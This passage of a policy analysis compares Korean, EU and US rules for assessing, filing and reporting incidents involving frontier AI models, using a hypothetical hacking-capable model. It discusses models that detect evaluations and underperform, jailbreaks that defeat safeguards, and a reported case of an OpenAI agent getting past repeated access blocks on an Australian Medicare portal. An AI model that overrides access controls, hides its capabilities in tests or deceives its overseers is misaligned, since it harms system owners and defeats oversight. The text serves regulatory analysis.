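The Korean guideline gives companies even more freedom. Eichen lists five factors to analyse but describes no formula for combining them. Suppose the assessors rate the cyber risk 5 out of 5 for severity and 2 out of 5 for likelihood. A company that multiplies the scores gets 10 out of 25 and may call the risk moderate. Another company might rank risks by severity first and put the same risk at the top of its list. How manageable a risk is depends on how the company supplies the model. A company can cut off an abusive account if customers use the model through its servers, but not once it has published the model's parameters for download.

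Before the law took effect, the industry group BSA (2025) asked the ministry to align the risk assessment factors across its draft rules. Otherwise, a company whose high-performance model is also used for high-impact purposes would have to rate the same hazard on two sets of factors.

The guideline recommends that a group with several kinds of expertise carry out the assessment, independently of the development, business and marketing teams. The security team that ran the first test could supply evidence, but if it reports to the head of development, it should not make the final assessment. The assessors can still work for the same company as these teams.

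The EU Code goes further by requiring outside evaluators in addition to the company's own, with two exceptions. A signatory does not need them if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable model that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. With two months until launch, the company in the example would have to start searching almost immediately.

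### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Before making this decision, a signatory of the Code needs its own standard. For each specified risk, its framework must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The framework also describes the safeguards that the company would need at each tier.

Suppose the company's framework sets a cyber tier at a score of 20 per cent on the test networks. Once a model reaches that tier, it must refuse requests for help with attacks, the company must monitor accounts for signs of hacking, and only vetted security firms may use the version without these restrictions. On the first test, the model scored 18 per cent, just short of the tier.

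The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, improvements made after the tests, and safeguards that people manage to defeat. The first result has an interval reaching 31 per cent, and ten attempts raised the score to 32 per cent, so any reasonable margin would put the model in the tier. But the Code does not specify the size of the margin or the number of attempts to count, so a company whose second test had come out at 19 per cent would have had to decide for itself whether its model belonged in the tier.

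A company can still release a model that reaches the tier, but it must apply the safeguards in its framework and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for cyber offence and for all the systemic risks together.

Eichen's account of the Korean steps contains no equivalent decision. The developer ranks its risks by severity and likelihood, plans mitigations for each, and sends the plans through an approval process that becomes stricter as the risk rises. The company sets the risk levels and chooses who approves the plans at each level. It might let a department head approve a plan to reduce biased answers but reserve plans for cyber risks for the board. The board could then approve a plan to reduce a risk without deciding whether the remaining risk was tolerable.

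### Reducing the risk and testing again

The company trains the model to refuse attack requests, adds a filter that blocks suspicious instructions, and starts monitoring accounts. In both systems, it then has to check whether the safeguards work. The Korean guideline recommends a repeat assessment, while the Code requires safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, such as prompts written to trick the model into ignoring its training. Testing with polite, direct requests would therefore not be enough. In the example, skilled testers get past the safeguards and take over three networks. The upper end of the interval is now 16 per cent, which is below the company's tier.

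That result holds only while the company controls the model. Thieves who copied the parameters could strip out the refusals and would then have the model that took over 16 networks. The EU's cybersecurity duty addresses this danger. Under the Code, a signatory sets a security goal that lists the attackers its defences should keep out. The list must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company can expect. State intelligence services would have an obvious interest in a model that is good at hacking, so the company would need a convincing reason to leave them out.

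The Korean guideline recommends an update every quarter. Under the Code, signatories update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something seriously undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. If somebody publishes a trick a month after release that lets the model take over 12 of the 50 networks, a Korean developer should not wait for its next quarterly update. Article 32 requires it to manage risks throughout the system's life. Eichen reports that the developer would also have to file again with the ministry within a month of discovering a new risk.

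### When a developer must hold a model back

Neither law requires a licence to release a general-purpose model. In Korea, nothing in Article 32 or in Eichen's summary requires a developer to keep a model off the market after a bad test result. The developer has three months to file its results after determining that the law covers the model, so the public could be using the model before the ministry sees the results. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to assess compliance before launch, which is sensible but not required.

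The ministry can issue corrective or suspension orders for non-compliance, as Park notes, so it would have to show a breach. That would be easy if a developer had assessed nothing, but harder if it had identified a grave cyber risk, reduced it a little and released the model. The ministry could argue that weak safeguards do not count as mitigation, but the Act has no standard for sufficient mitigation, and a court might have to set one. The September 2025 drafts did call for operators to stop or roll back problematic releases as needed, according to Baker Botts, but as part of incident management, after something had gone wrong.

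Article 55 does not ban release either. The Code comes much closer to a ban, because signatories commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If the safeguards in the example had failed on 15 networks, the company would have had to improve them or restrict access before going ahead. The company still makes the first judgement. Separately, Article 93 of the EU Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

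### Who has signed the Code

About two dozen companies had signed the full Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's list at that time. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Safety and Security chapter does not apply to them for now.

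A provider that has not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55. Until harmonised EU standards exist for these models, the provider must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

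If the company in the example had not signed the Code, it could replace capability tiers with an estimate of expected damage if it could explain why the estimate gave comparable protection. It would probably still do much of the same work, and it would have to defend each departure from the Code. So although the Code is voluntary, it also influences companies that have not signed it.

### How the process can fail

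The company in the example chose the 20 per cent threshold for its cyber tier. Had it chosen 35 per cent, the model would have stayed below the threshold even with ten attempts per network. A company can set a high threshold in advance if it expects a strong result, or revise its framework after an unwelcome one. Under the Code, it would have to justify to the AI Office its threshold and any revision of the framework, whereas Korean law does not clearly require it to have a threshold.

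Published frameworks suggest that this is a real weakness. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. The Code uses different criteria, so a low score does not prove a breach, but a signatory would struggle to apply the Code's acceptance test without limits of this kind.

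An earlier comparison was more encouraging. In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found such passages from at least five companies. The draft therefore contained little that was entirely new to the industry, though a relevant passage shows only that a company has described a practice. The researchers explicitly declined to judge legal compliance.

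The two studies are compatible, because companies had written down many of the procedures but had seldom committed to the result that would make them stop. Both studies relied on public documents, but the AI Office receives fuller versions of the frameworks and the Model Reports, so it can check compliance in ways that outside researchers cannot.

Assessors may also be less independent than they appear. The Korean guideline separates them from developers and sales staff, but all of them may answer to a chief executive who has promised investors a launch date. The EU's outside evaluators are more independent, but the developer normally chooses them, pays them and controls their access. An evaluator who gets one week with the model, and only with the safeguards on, will probably find less than the company's own team did. Evaluators can cite the Code's requirement for adequate time and access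 if they disagree with the developer, but they still have an interest in being hired again.

Another problem is that a model may be able to distinguish a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group. The experiment showed that models can make this distinction when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result.

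If the hypothetical model behaved differently during testing, the company's figures could be wrong in either direction. The model might recognise a simulated network from its artificial machine names and underperform, in which case 32 per cent is too low. It might also attack more readily because it treats the exercise as a game. The result with safeguards is the most worrying, since a model that detects red-team prompts could refuse them and still help a real criminal. The Code requires signatories to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations. Eichen's summary of the Korean guideline mentions no similar requirement, but a careful developer would still check for deception, for example by comparing test behaviour with anonymised records of actual use.

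The draft Korean notice would require developers to report incidents in which an assessed risk becomes real. BSA argues that a broad definition of these incidents could encourage companies to assess fewer risks so that they have fewer incidents to report. The argument serves BSA's members, who would like a narrower reporting duty, but the incentive would exist wherever a company writes its own list of risks.

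### Vague duties or flexible ones

The main objection to the Korean rules is that companies cannot tell how to comply. BSA complains that the draft notice does not make clear whether harm to someone's "body" means physical injury, or how serious an infringement of rights has to be. It also says the draft does not explain how the notice would fit with the existing guideline. Until that is settled, a developer that follows the guideline's quarterly schedule cannot be sure whether it is meeting a legal duty or doing more than the law requires.

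BKL reports that government officials held more than 70 consultations on the rules below the Act and wanted those rules to be flexible and predictable, and to burden companies as little as possible. Flexibility is easy to defend for test methods. If the notice had prescribed the 50-network test, models might have mastered it within a year, and developers would have kept running it after it had stopped being very informative.

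Park argues that legislators should keep legal duties clear and get flexibility by relying on international industry standards, which experts can update. This approach would help more with test methods and assessors' qualifications than with deciding how much cyber risk the public should bear, which is a political question in which the industry has a stake.

The ministry's notice could require each developer to write down, before final testing, which results would keep the model off the market. The developer would still choose the tests and the threshold, but would have to explain any later decision to ignore them. Article 32(3) already allows the minister to set implementation methods, so this might not require amending the Act.

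## Filing safety results and keeping technical documents

After assessing a covered model, the developer must report on the assessment to a regulator. Korea requires one main filing, which may come after the public has started using the model. In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission early and keep technical documents. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it also submits its safety framework and a Model Report.

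### The Korean submission

Article 32(2) of the AI Basic Act requires the developer to submit the results of its safety work to the minister, but sets no deadline. According to Baker Botts, the September 2025 draft of the ministry's notice sets the first deadline at three months after "confirmation" and requires a further submission within a month of a material change or a new risk. Eichen gives the same periods for the January 2026 guideline. The notice was still a draft in August 2026, so its deadlines were not binding at that point, although the duty to file was.

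The three months begin when the developer determines that its system meets the conditions for high-performance AI. Neither summary gives a deadline for this decision, so a developer that delays it also delays the filing. Eichen's wording, "determining whether" an AI meets the criteria, could literally require a filing even when the system does not meet them, but it would be odd to require safety results for a system the law does not cover.

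According to Eichen, the submission describes the developer's risk management and its system for responding to incidents. The right-hand column shows what the company with the hacking model from the previous section might write.

| Part of the submission | What the developer documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse, with the evidence for them | Criminals could use the model to break into company networks |
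| Risk assessment | Severity, likelihood and the other factors, and who made the assessment | The model took over 16 of 50 test networks |
| Mitigation | Priorities, safeguards and the approval of each plan | Refusal training, a filter and account monitoring, approved by the board |
| Repeat assessment | Whether the safeguards worked | The model took over 3 of 50 networks |
| Incident monitoring | What counts as an incident and how the company looks for one | Alerts when an account directs the model at a real network |
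| Incident response | The team, its procedures and staff training | A team on call that can suspend accounts |

It would make sense for a developer to attach its compute calculation to the guideline's forms. Eichen mentions no duty to send raw test logs, so a company could report the 16 networks without showing what the model did on any of them.

Article 32 does not require the ministry to approve the submission, reply to it or publish it, so a developer cannot treat silence as approval. The ministry could read the file a year later, after an accident, and conclude that the safeguards had been inadequate from the start.

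A foreign developer large enough to need a local representative has to involve that representative in the filing. Cooley describes the representative as legally responsible for answering government inquiries and for safety reports. The representative may be a small office or an outside firm in Seoul that had no part in building the model, so the developer has to give it enough information to answer questions about the model.

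The September 2025 draft also called for annual submissions after the first. Eichen's summary of the January guideline mentions only filings triggered by a modification or a new risk. Without an annual filing, the ministry might hear nothing more about a model whose developer found no new risks, even if the developer had stopped looking for them.

### The EU's separate papers

The first document developers file in the EU is the Article 52 notification, which must show that the model meets the threshold. For most developers, that means giving an estimate of training compute and explaining how they arrived at it. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, so the existence of a covered model should become public even though most of the paperwork does not.

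The safety framework and the Model Report come from the Code. According to the Korean AI Safety Institute's announcement *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), the Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, while its Transparency chapter applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to give the AI Office a Model Report as such.

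A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the framework. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must also state the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. For the hacking model, one such condition might be that someone publishes a reliable way around its refusals.

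Technical documentation under Article 53 has a different purpose. It records how the developer built the model, and the authorities receive it only on request. Annex XI lists the contents:

- the tasks the model can perform, its architecture and number of parameters, its inputs and outputs, and its licence
- the training method and the main design choices, with the reasons for them
- the origin of the training data and how the developer selected and cleaned it
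- the compute, training time and energy used
- for models with systemic risk, the evaluation results, adversarial tests and system architecture

The fourth group of documents goes to companies that build their own products on the model, such as the maker of a hiring tool. Annex XII requires the developer to give them enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties. It covers the model's technical requirements, the formats and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not require the developer to share the results of its hacking tests. Under the Code, signatories answer requests for further information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

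| Document | Recipient | First due | Updates | How long the developer keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean submission | The minister | Three months after determining that the law covers the system | Within one month of a riskier modification or a new risk | Article 32 sets no period |
| EU notification | Commission | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will | None scheduled | No fixed period |
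| Safety framework | AI Office | Five business days after the signatory confirms it | Review at least every 12 months | Supporting records for ten years after release |
| Model Report | AI Office | By release | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Supporting records for ten years after release |
| Annex XI documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Ready at release | When the relevant facts change | Ten years after release |
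| Annex XII information | Companies building on the model | Ready at release | When the relevant facts change | Ten years after release |

The ten-year periods in the table come from the Code. For providers outside the EU, the Act separately requires their authorised representative in the Union to keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. Korea's five-year record-keeping rule applies to high-impact AI.

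A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the Annex XI and XII documents unless the model poses systemic risk. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data used to train it.

### One model's calendar

Suppose the company with the hacking model has signed the Code, its earlier models were below both compute thresholds, and Korea's final notice keeps the guideline's deadlines. The company trains the model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the cluster described earlier, which takes 116 days. It releases the model in both markets in August 2027. In January 2028, it starts selling an upgrade that is better at hacking.

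| Date | Event or filing | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company estimates the compute for its planned training run | Before |
| 18 January | Last day to notify the Commission | Before |
| 1 February | Training begins | Before |
| 15 February | Last day to confirm the safety framework | Before |
| 22 February | Last day to give the AI Office access to the framework | Before |
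| 28 May | Training ends | Before |
| 14 June | The company determines that the model meets Korea's three conditions | Before |
| 9 August | **Release in Korea and the EU.** Model Report due; Annex XI and XII documents ready | At release |
| 14 September | Last day for the Korean submission | After |
| 20 December | Tests show that the planned upgrade raises the cyber risk | Before the upgrade |
| 7 January 2028 | The company completes the updated Model Report | Before the upgrade |
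| 10 January | **Release of the upgrade** | |
| 14 January | Last day to give the AI Office the updated report | After the upgrade |
| 20 January | Last day for the further Korean submission | After the upgrade |
| 7 July | Next six-monthly Model Report update, unless an exception applies | After |
| 9 August | Last day to review the framework | After |
| 14 September | Annual Korean submission, if the final notice requires one | After |
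| 9 August 2037 | Ten years since release; the company can discard its EU records on the original model | After |

Some of these deadlines could be later. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, it can deliver an interim Model Report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later, on 30 August. The January deadline in Korea assumes that the month starts with the test result, which is the cautious reading. If the month starts only when the upgrade goes on sale, the company has until 10 February.

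The upgrade would probably not need a second EU notification, because the Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later work on the same main training run as part of the same model. A successor trained from scratch would need its own notification. Under the Code, the company must finish assessing the upgrade and updating the report before the upgrade goes on sale, but it may send the updated report to the AI Office a few days afterwards.

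The Commission hears about this model almost seven months before release, while the Korean ministry may hear about it five weeks after release. In January 2026, ZDNet Korea reported a statement by the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, that Article 32 is meant to prepare for the sudden arrival of superintelligent AI, beyond anything the leading companies had yet built. If such a system did arrive suddenly, a deadline three months after the developer's own decision would give the ministry poor warning.

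Starting the Korean period earlier would help. The company in the example knew its approximate compute in January and passed 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of March, so it could have sent the ministry a one-page notice then and the full results at release. The ministry could also set a deadline for developers to decide whether the other two conditions hold.

### What a filing proves

A filing proves what the developer told the regulator on a certain date, but not that the tests were sound or that the safeguards work. The company in the example chose the 50 networks, ran the attacks and wrote the account of them. An official who reads "3 out of 50 with safeguards" cannot tell from the figure whether skilled attackers tested the safeguards for a month or two colleagues tested them for an afternoon.

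The Model Report gives the AI Office a little more information. The company must include reports from outside evaluators where it has them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let officials see what the model did, but five is very few. The company's second test involved 500 attempts. If the model showed signs in 50 of those attempts that it had recognised the test, five random samples would miss all of them about 59 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for fifty samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but to do so it must either suspect a problem or ask routinely.

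Confidentiality also limits who can check the results. Rival developers and academic researchers are often best able to notice that a test was too easy, but they normally see at most a summary. Some US states rely more heavily on duties to publish safety information, which give outsiders more to check, but the published versions leave out sensitive detail.

Filing is still useful because the developer has to commit to an account before it knows how events will turn out. If the hacking model later disables a hospital's computers, the company cannot plausibly claim that it never considered such an attack, because it described one in its report. A regulator can also compare reports from several developers. If four companies give their models ten attempts at each network and a fifth allows only one, the regulator can ask the fifth to explain the difference, even though its report might have looked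 thorough on its own.

Filing also affects the company internally, because someone has to assemble the results and put their name to the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. An employee who disagrees then has a specific document to object to. This effect is stronger when the filing comes before release. A Korean developer can prepare its submission after customers have started using the model, when withdrawing it would be much more expensive.

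### Trade secrets and duplicate reports

Developers have good reasons to worry about what they give regulators. Details of training data and design choices could help a competitor. A report explaining how testers got past the safeguards on a model capable of hacking could help criminals, so the regulator's computers become a target.

While experts were drafting the EU's Code, industry commenters objected that proposed questions about the number and type of chips, who owned them and where they were went beyond the AI Act. They wanted to give estimated ranges instead. The final documentation form partly allows this. Developers report the number of parameters to the authorities to at least two significant figures, but give companies building on the model only a range.

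Reporting compute in ranges works for most purposes. An official who knows that a model used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP knows that it meets Korea's compute condition. Ranges are useless close to the threshold, where the official needs to know whether the total was 9.6 × 10²⁵ or 10.1 × 10²⁵. Giving the regulator exact figures and everyone else ranges is a reasonable compromise, provided the regulator can keep the exact figures confidential.

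In the EU, Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Article 32 of the Korean Act has no confidentiality clause, so developers have to rely on general law. Korea's freedom of information statute exempts business secrets whose release would seriously harm a company's legitimate interests, but not information that needs to be public to protect people's lives or health from dangers caused by a business. A report on a dangerous model might fall within that exception. A developer would therefore want the ministry to specify in its notice how officials will handle requests for the developer's file.

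The complaint about duplicate paperwork is easier to resolve. The Korean submission and the Model Report draw on the same tests but have different deadlines and headings. BSA adds that companies may have to do the Korean work twice, because the ministry could finalise its notice and then change the requirements after the working group reviews the Act. That is a fair argument for keeping the forms simple but a weaker one for postponing the notice, since the duty to file is already in force and developers do not know what a sufficient filing looks like.

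Both systems allow some reuse of documents. The Code lets a signatory refer in its Model Report to information it has already given the AI Office, and write one report for several models if their risk assessments make sense only together. In Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) announced that businesses would be treated as having met duties under the Act if they fulfilled duties under other laws, such as those on digital medical products. The ministry had consulted the authorities for medicines, finance, nuclear safety and personal data.

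That provision will seldom help developers comply with Article 32. Baker Botts describes it in connection with high-impact AI, and the regulators the ministry consulted supervise particular uses such as medical devices. No other Korean law requires developers to assess a general-purpose model for severe risks, so they have no equivalent report to reuse. The Korean guideline lets businesses use a comparable EU assessment only for the impact assessment of high-impact AI, though Eichen reports that the ministry is working out how to recognise specific foreign frameworks.

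The ministry could extend the same approach to high-performance AI by accepting an EU Model Report with a short Korean supplement. For the hacking model, the supplement would describe the internal approval process, the incident response team, and any risks specific to Korea, such as the model's ability to write convincing phishing messages in Korean. The company would avoid most of the duplicate work, and the ministry would receive a fuller report than its own rules clearly require. This would work only if the developer were willing to give the ministry the report it wrote for the EU.

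### Filings by late 2026

No Article 32 submission appears to have become public by mid-November 2026, as one would expect if developers accepted the ministry's statement that no existing model was covered. ZDNet Korea's November overview of frontier AI rules describes the duty to submit results to the minister but mentions no company that has done so. A developer could still have filed confidentially, because neither it nor the ministry would have to announce the filing.

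The EU has probably received many more. Several of the largest developers have signed the Code and released new models since August 2025, when the duties began to apply, so Model Reports for those models should exist. This is an inference from the companies' commitments, and the AI Office initially promised leniency to signatories that had not yet met all their commitments. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

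The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began only on 2 August 2026. The next month, *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, noted reports that the AI Office had already started to use those powers.

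## Reporting serious incidents

The filings described so far mostly cover what a developer expects its model to do. When something goes wrong, the developer may also have to tell a regulator within days or even hours. These deadlines are fairly easy to compare, but the legal definitions of an incident vary more, and a company must first decide whether the event meets the definition.

### What counts as an incident

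Article 32 of the Korean Act requires developers of high-performance AI to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but the ministry's draft notice defines the term. In BSA's translation, an incident occurs when an AI malfunction "or a similar cause" makes a risk to life, body or fundamental rights materialise, or seriously harms public safety.

Only the public safety part of that definition requires serious harm. BSA says that incidents clearly have to be severe, but within a page it complains that developers would have to report problems as small as an inaccurate answer. The literal wording supports the complaint. The *Government of Australia* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, describes a $439,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department, partly with generative AI. Academics found invented references in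 it, and Deloitte refunded part of the fee. If a covered model made the same mistakes in work for a private client in Korea, the client could claim a loss of property, and property is one of those fundamental rights.

The ministry's January guideline is narrower. According to Eichen, it defines incidents as events with a *significant* impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety. Its examples are harmful or illegal outputs, unintended exposure of personal or sensitive information, major malfunctions or loss of control, and physical or social harm from outputs.

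Neither definition clearly covers deliberate misuse. If criminals use the hacking model from the earlier sections to shut down a hospital, the model has worked as they intended, which may not count as a "malfunction" or a "similar cause". The ministry could argue that the safeguards malfunctioned, but that argument fails if the developer never installed any. The final notice should therefore mention misuse explicitly.

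The EU definition, in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, lists results. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Here too, the part about fundamental rights has no minimum severity. But a company has to identify a legal obligation that somebody breached, which is a more definite task than judging whether a constitutional right was harmed.

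California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines a "critical safety incident" in a way that requires actual harm in all but one case. The definition covers deaths and injuries that follow from a loss of control over a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, the parameters that make it work. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Even if no harm results, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

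The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It counted a model acting without a user's request as a reportable incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's, so the narrower Californian test is the safer guide to what New York will require.

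### The deadlines

| Rules | Event | First report due | Period starts when | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: guideline and draft notice | Safety incident involving high-performance AI | 24 hours | The developer becomes aware of the incident | Guideline not binding; notice still a draft in August |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement | Applies to signatories |
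| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Same | Same |
| EU Article 73, for high-risk systems | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The provider becomes aware of the incident | No practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
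| | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Same | Same |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the incident | In force |
| | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | Same | In force |
| New York | Serious safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

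Korea's draft notice also requires two later reports. Under Article 8(3), the developer must describe its initial response within seven days of the first report and the outcome within 15 days of that same report. If the developer first reports an incident on 2 March, the second report is due by 9 March and the third by 17 March. The third must explain the cause, the scale of the harm, what the developer has done about any remaining risk and how it will prevent similar incidents.

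None of these Korean deadlines was binding in August 2026, because the guideline only recommends them and the notice was still a draft. ZDNet Korea's 14 November summary of Article 32 includes no deadline for reporting incidents. Unless the ministry has finalised the notice since August, a developer that monitors its model, responds to incidents and files its safety results can plausibly claim to comply even if it doesn't report an incident within 24 hours.

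Even a final notice might face a legal challenge. Article 32(3) lets the minister set methods for carrying out the Act's duties, and a developer could argue that reporting to the ministry is a new duty rather than a method for carrying out an existing one. BSA describes incident reporting as an "additional" obligation. The ministry could answer that telling the authorities is an ordinary part of responding to an accident. That seems the better argument, but an express reporting duty in the Act would settle the question.

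Suppliers of high-impact AI in Korea have no corresponding deadline. Eichen's summary of their duties lists incident procedures and a channel for complaints, but not a duty to report incidents to the ministry. A Korean hiring tool could therefore discriminate for months without its maker having to report it to the ministry, while the EU will require a report for a comparable breach of fundamental rights.

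That EU duty, set out in Article 73, will in practice start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Article 73 formally began to apply with most of the Act on 2 August 2026, because it is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties for high-risk systems. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until the later dates.

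Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The table lists the periods the Code sets for meeting this requirement. A provider that has not signed the Code can propose different periods, but would have difficulty justifying waiting a month to report a death.

BSA objects that Korea's 24-hour deadline does not match EU rules, citing Article 73. The Code is a better comparison because it covers the same kind of model, and its shortest deadline is still twice as long as Korea's. The deadlines for the final report differ much more. Korea wants a complete account 15 days after the first report, whereas a signatory of the Code updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends its final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. BSA is right that 15 days may be too short to establish why a model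 misbehaved, since the same instructions can produce different behaviour each time.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks on Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with figures on the public health insurance scheme. Australian officials cited by the AI Incident Database say the agent opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The database's *Services Australia* page lists that agency as the harmed party.

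OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. According to ZDNet Korea, the government later said that OpenAI had not disclosed enough. The government now plans a law to make incident reports compulsory.

The deadlines depend on when in August OpenAI found out. The table gives the deadlines if it found out on the first or last day of the month, assuming that each set of rules applied and the event met its definition.

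| Rules | Did the event meet the definition? | Due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Due if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, draft notice | Uncertain; probably if the files contained personal data | 2 August | 1 September |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September |
| EU Article 73 | Probably not | 16 August | 15 September |
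| California | Probably not | 16 August | 15 September |
| New York | Probably not under California's test; arguably under the 2025 version | 4 August | 3 September |

Under the Korean draft, an agent that keeps going after repeated refusals could reasonably count as malfunctioning, but it is less clear which risk materialised. If the statistics service held only totals, the agent invaded nobody's privacy, and opening such files does not obviously do serious harm to public safety. If some of the files identified patients, the case for reporting would be strong. The guideline more clearly supports reporting, because its examples include loss of control and the exposure of sensitive information, although the impact would still have to be significant.

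The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. An agent that breaks into a government server fits that category fairly well, though the breach may not count as *serious*. Article 3(49), on which the reporting duty in Article 55 is based, also does not mention cybersecurity, so a provider could argue that a break-in must be reported only if it also led to one of the four results listed there. But a signatory making that argument would have trouble explaining why the Code has a separate deadline for such breaches.

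Article 73 is less likely to apply. A research agent is not normally a high-risk system, and nothing in the officials' account suggests a death, a broken service or serious damage. Only a breach of data protection obligations might have qualified as a serious incident, depending on what the files contained.

California's law was already in force, and OpenAI has its headquarters there, but the event probably fell outside the definition. Nobody died or was injured. The relevant part of the definition covers a model that deceives its own developer, whereas this agent got around the Australian government's controls. Under the 2025 version of New York's Act, officials could have argued that the agent acted without a user's request and showed an increased risk of critical harm. That would have been a matter of judgement too, because the user requested the research, though presumably not the break-in.

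If the event was reportable, a first report on 10 September would have missed the Korean and Code deadlines no matter which day in August OpenAI learned of it. It would also have missed New York's deadline, unless OpenAI took several days or weeks to determine that the event was an incident. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI learned of the intrusion on or after 26 August.

Meeting these deadlines would not necessarily have helped Australia. Developers report to the authority that enforces each law, and none of the reporting rules requires them to warn the owner of a system their model broke into. An official in Brussels or Sacramento could have passed the warning on, but Services Australia needed to know which files to check and which server to clean. The simplest addition to any of these rules would be to require developers to notify an identifiable victim at the same time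 as the regulator.

### When the company notices

OpenAI discovered the intrusion at least 44 days after it happened, and possibly as many as 74. Even Korea's 24-hour deadline, the strictest that might have applied, would not have required a report before 2 August. For incidents like this one, better monitoring would speed up reporting more than a shorter deadline would.

Every reporting period starts when the company learns or decides something, so a company that monitors its agents closely will have more incidents to report than one that seldom checks. Separate monitoring duties partly correct this imbalance. The Korean guideline recommends continuous monitoring for incidents and early warning signs, and signatories of the Code commit to checking outside sources such as news reports and incident databases. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its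 Office of Emergency Services.

BSA wants the Korean reporting period to start only once an operator has confirmed that a reportable incident occurred. It points out that the draft does not specify whether suspicion, reasonable belief or confirmation is enough, and companies need to know. But confirmation is the worst of the three for the regulator, because a company could delay the deadline by investigating slowly. Article 73 of the EU rules handles this better. It requires a report as soon as the provider has established a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and no later than the fixed periods allow, but lets the provider send an incomplete report first.

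A developer may also depend on others to tell it about an incident. If a hospital's software supplier builds a product on a large model and the product fails, the supplier will probably know before the developer does. BSA complains that the Korean draft does not say which of them must report. In the EU, a business that uses a high-risk system must immediately inform the system's provider of a serious incident. Korea cannot easily copy that rule while the ministry treats such businesses as users without duties.

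### Tests, near misses and scattered harm

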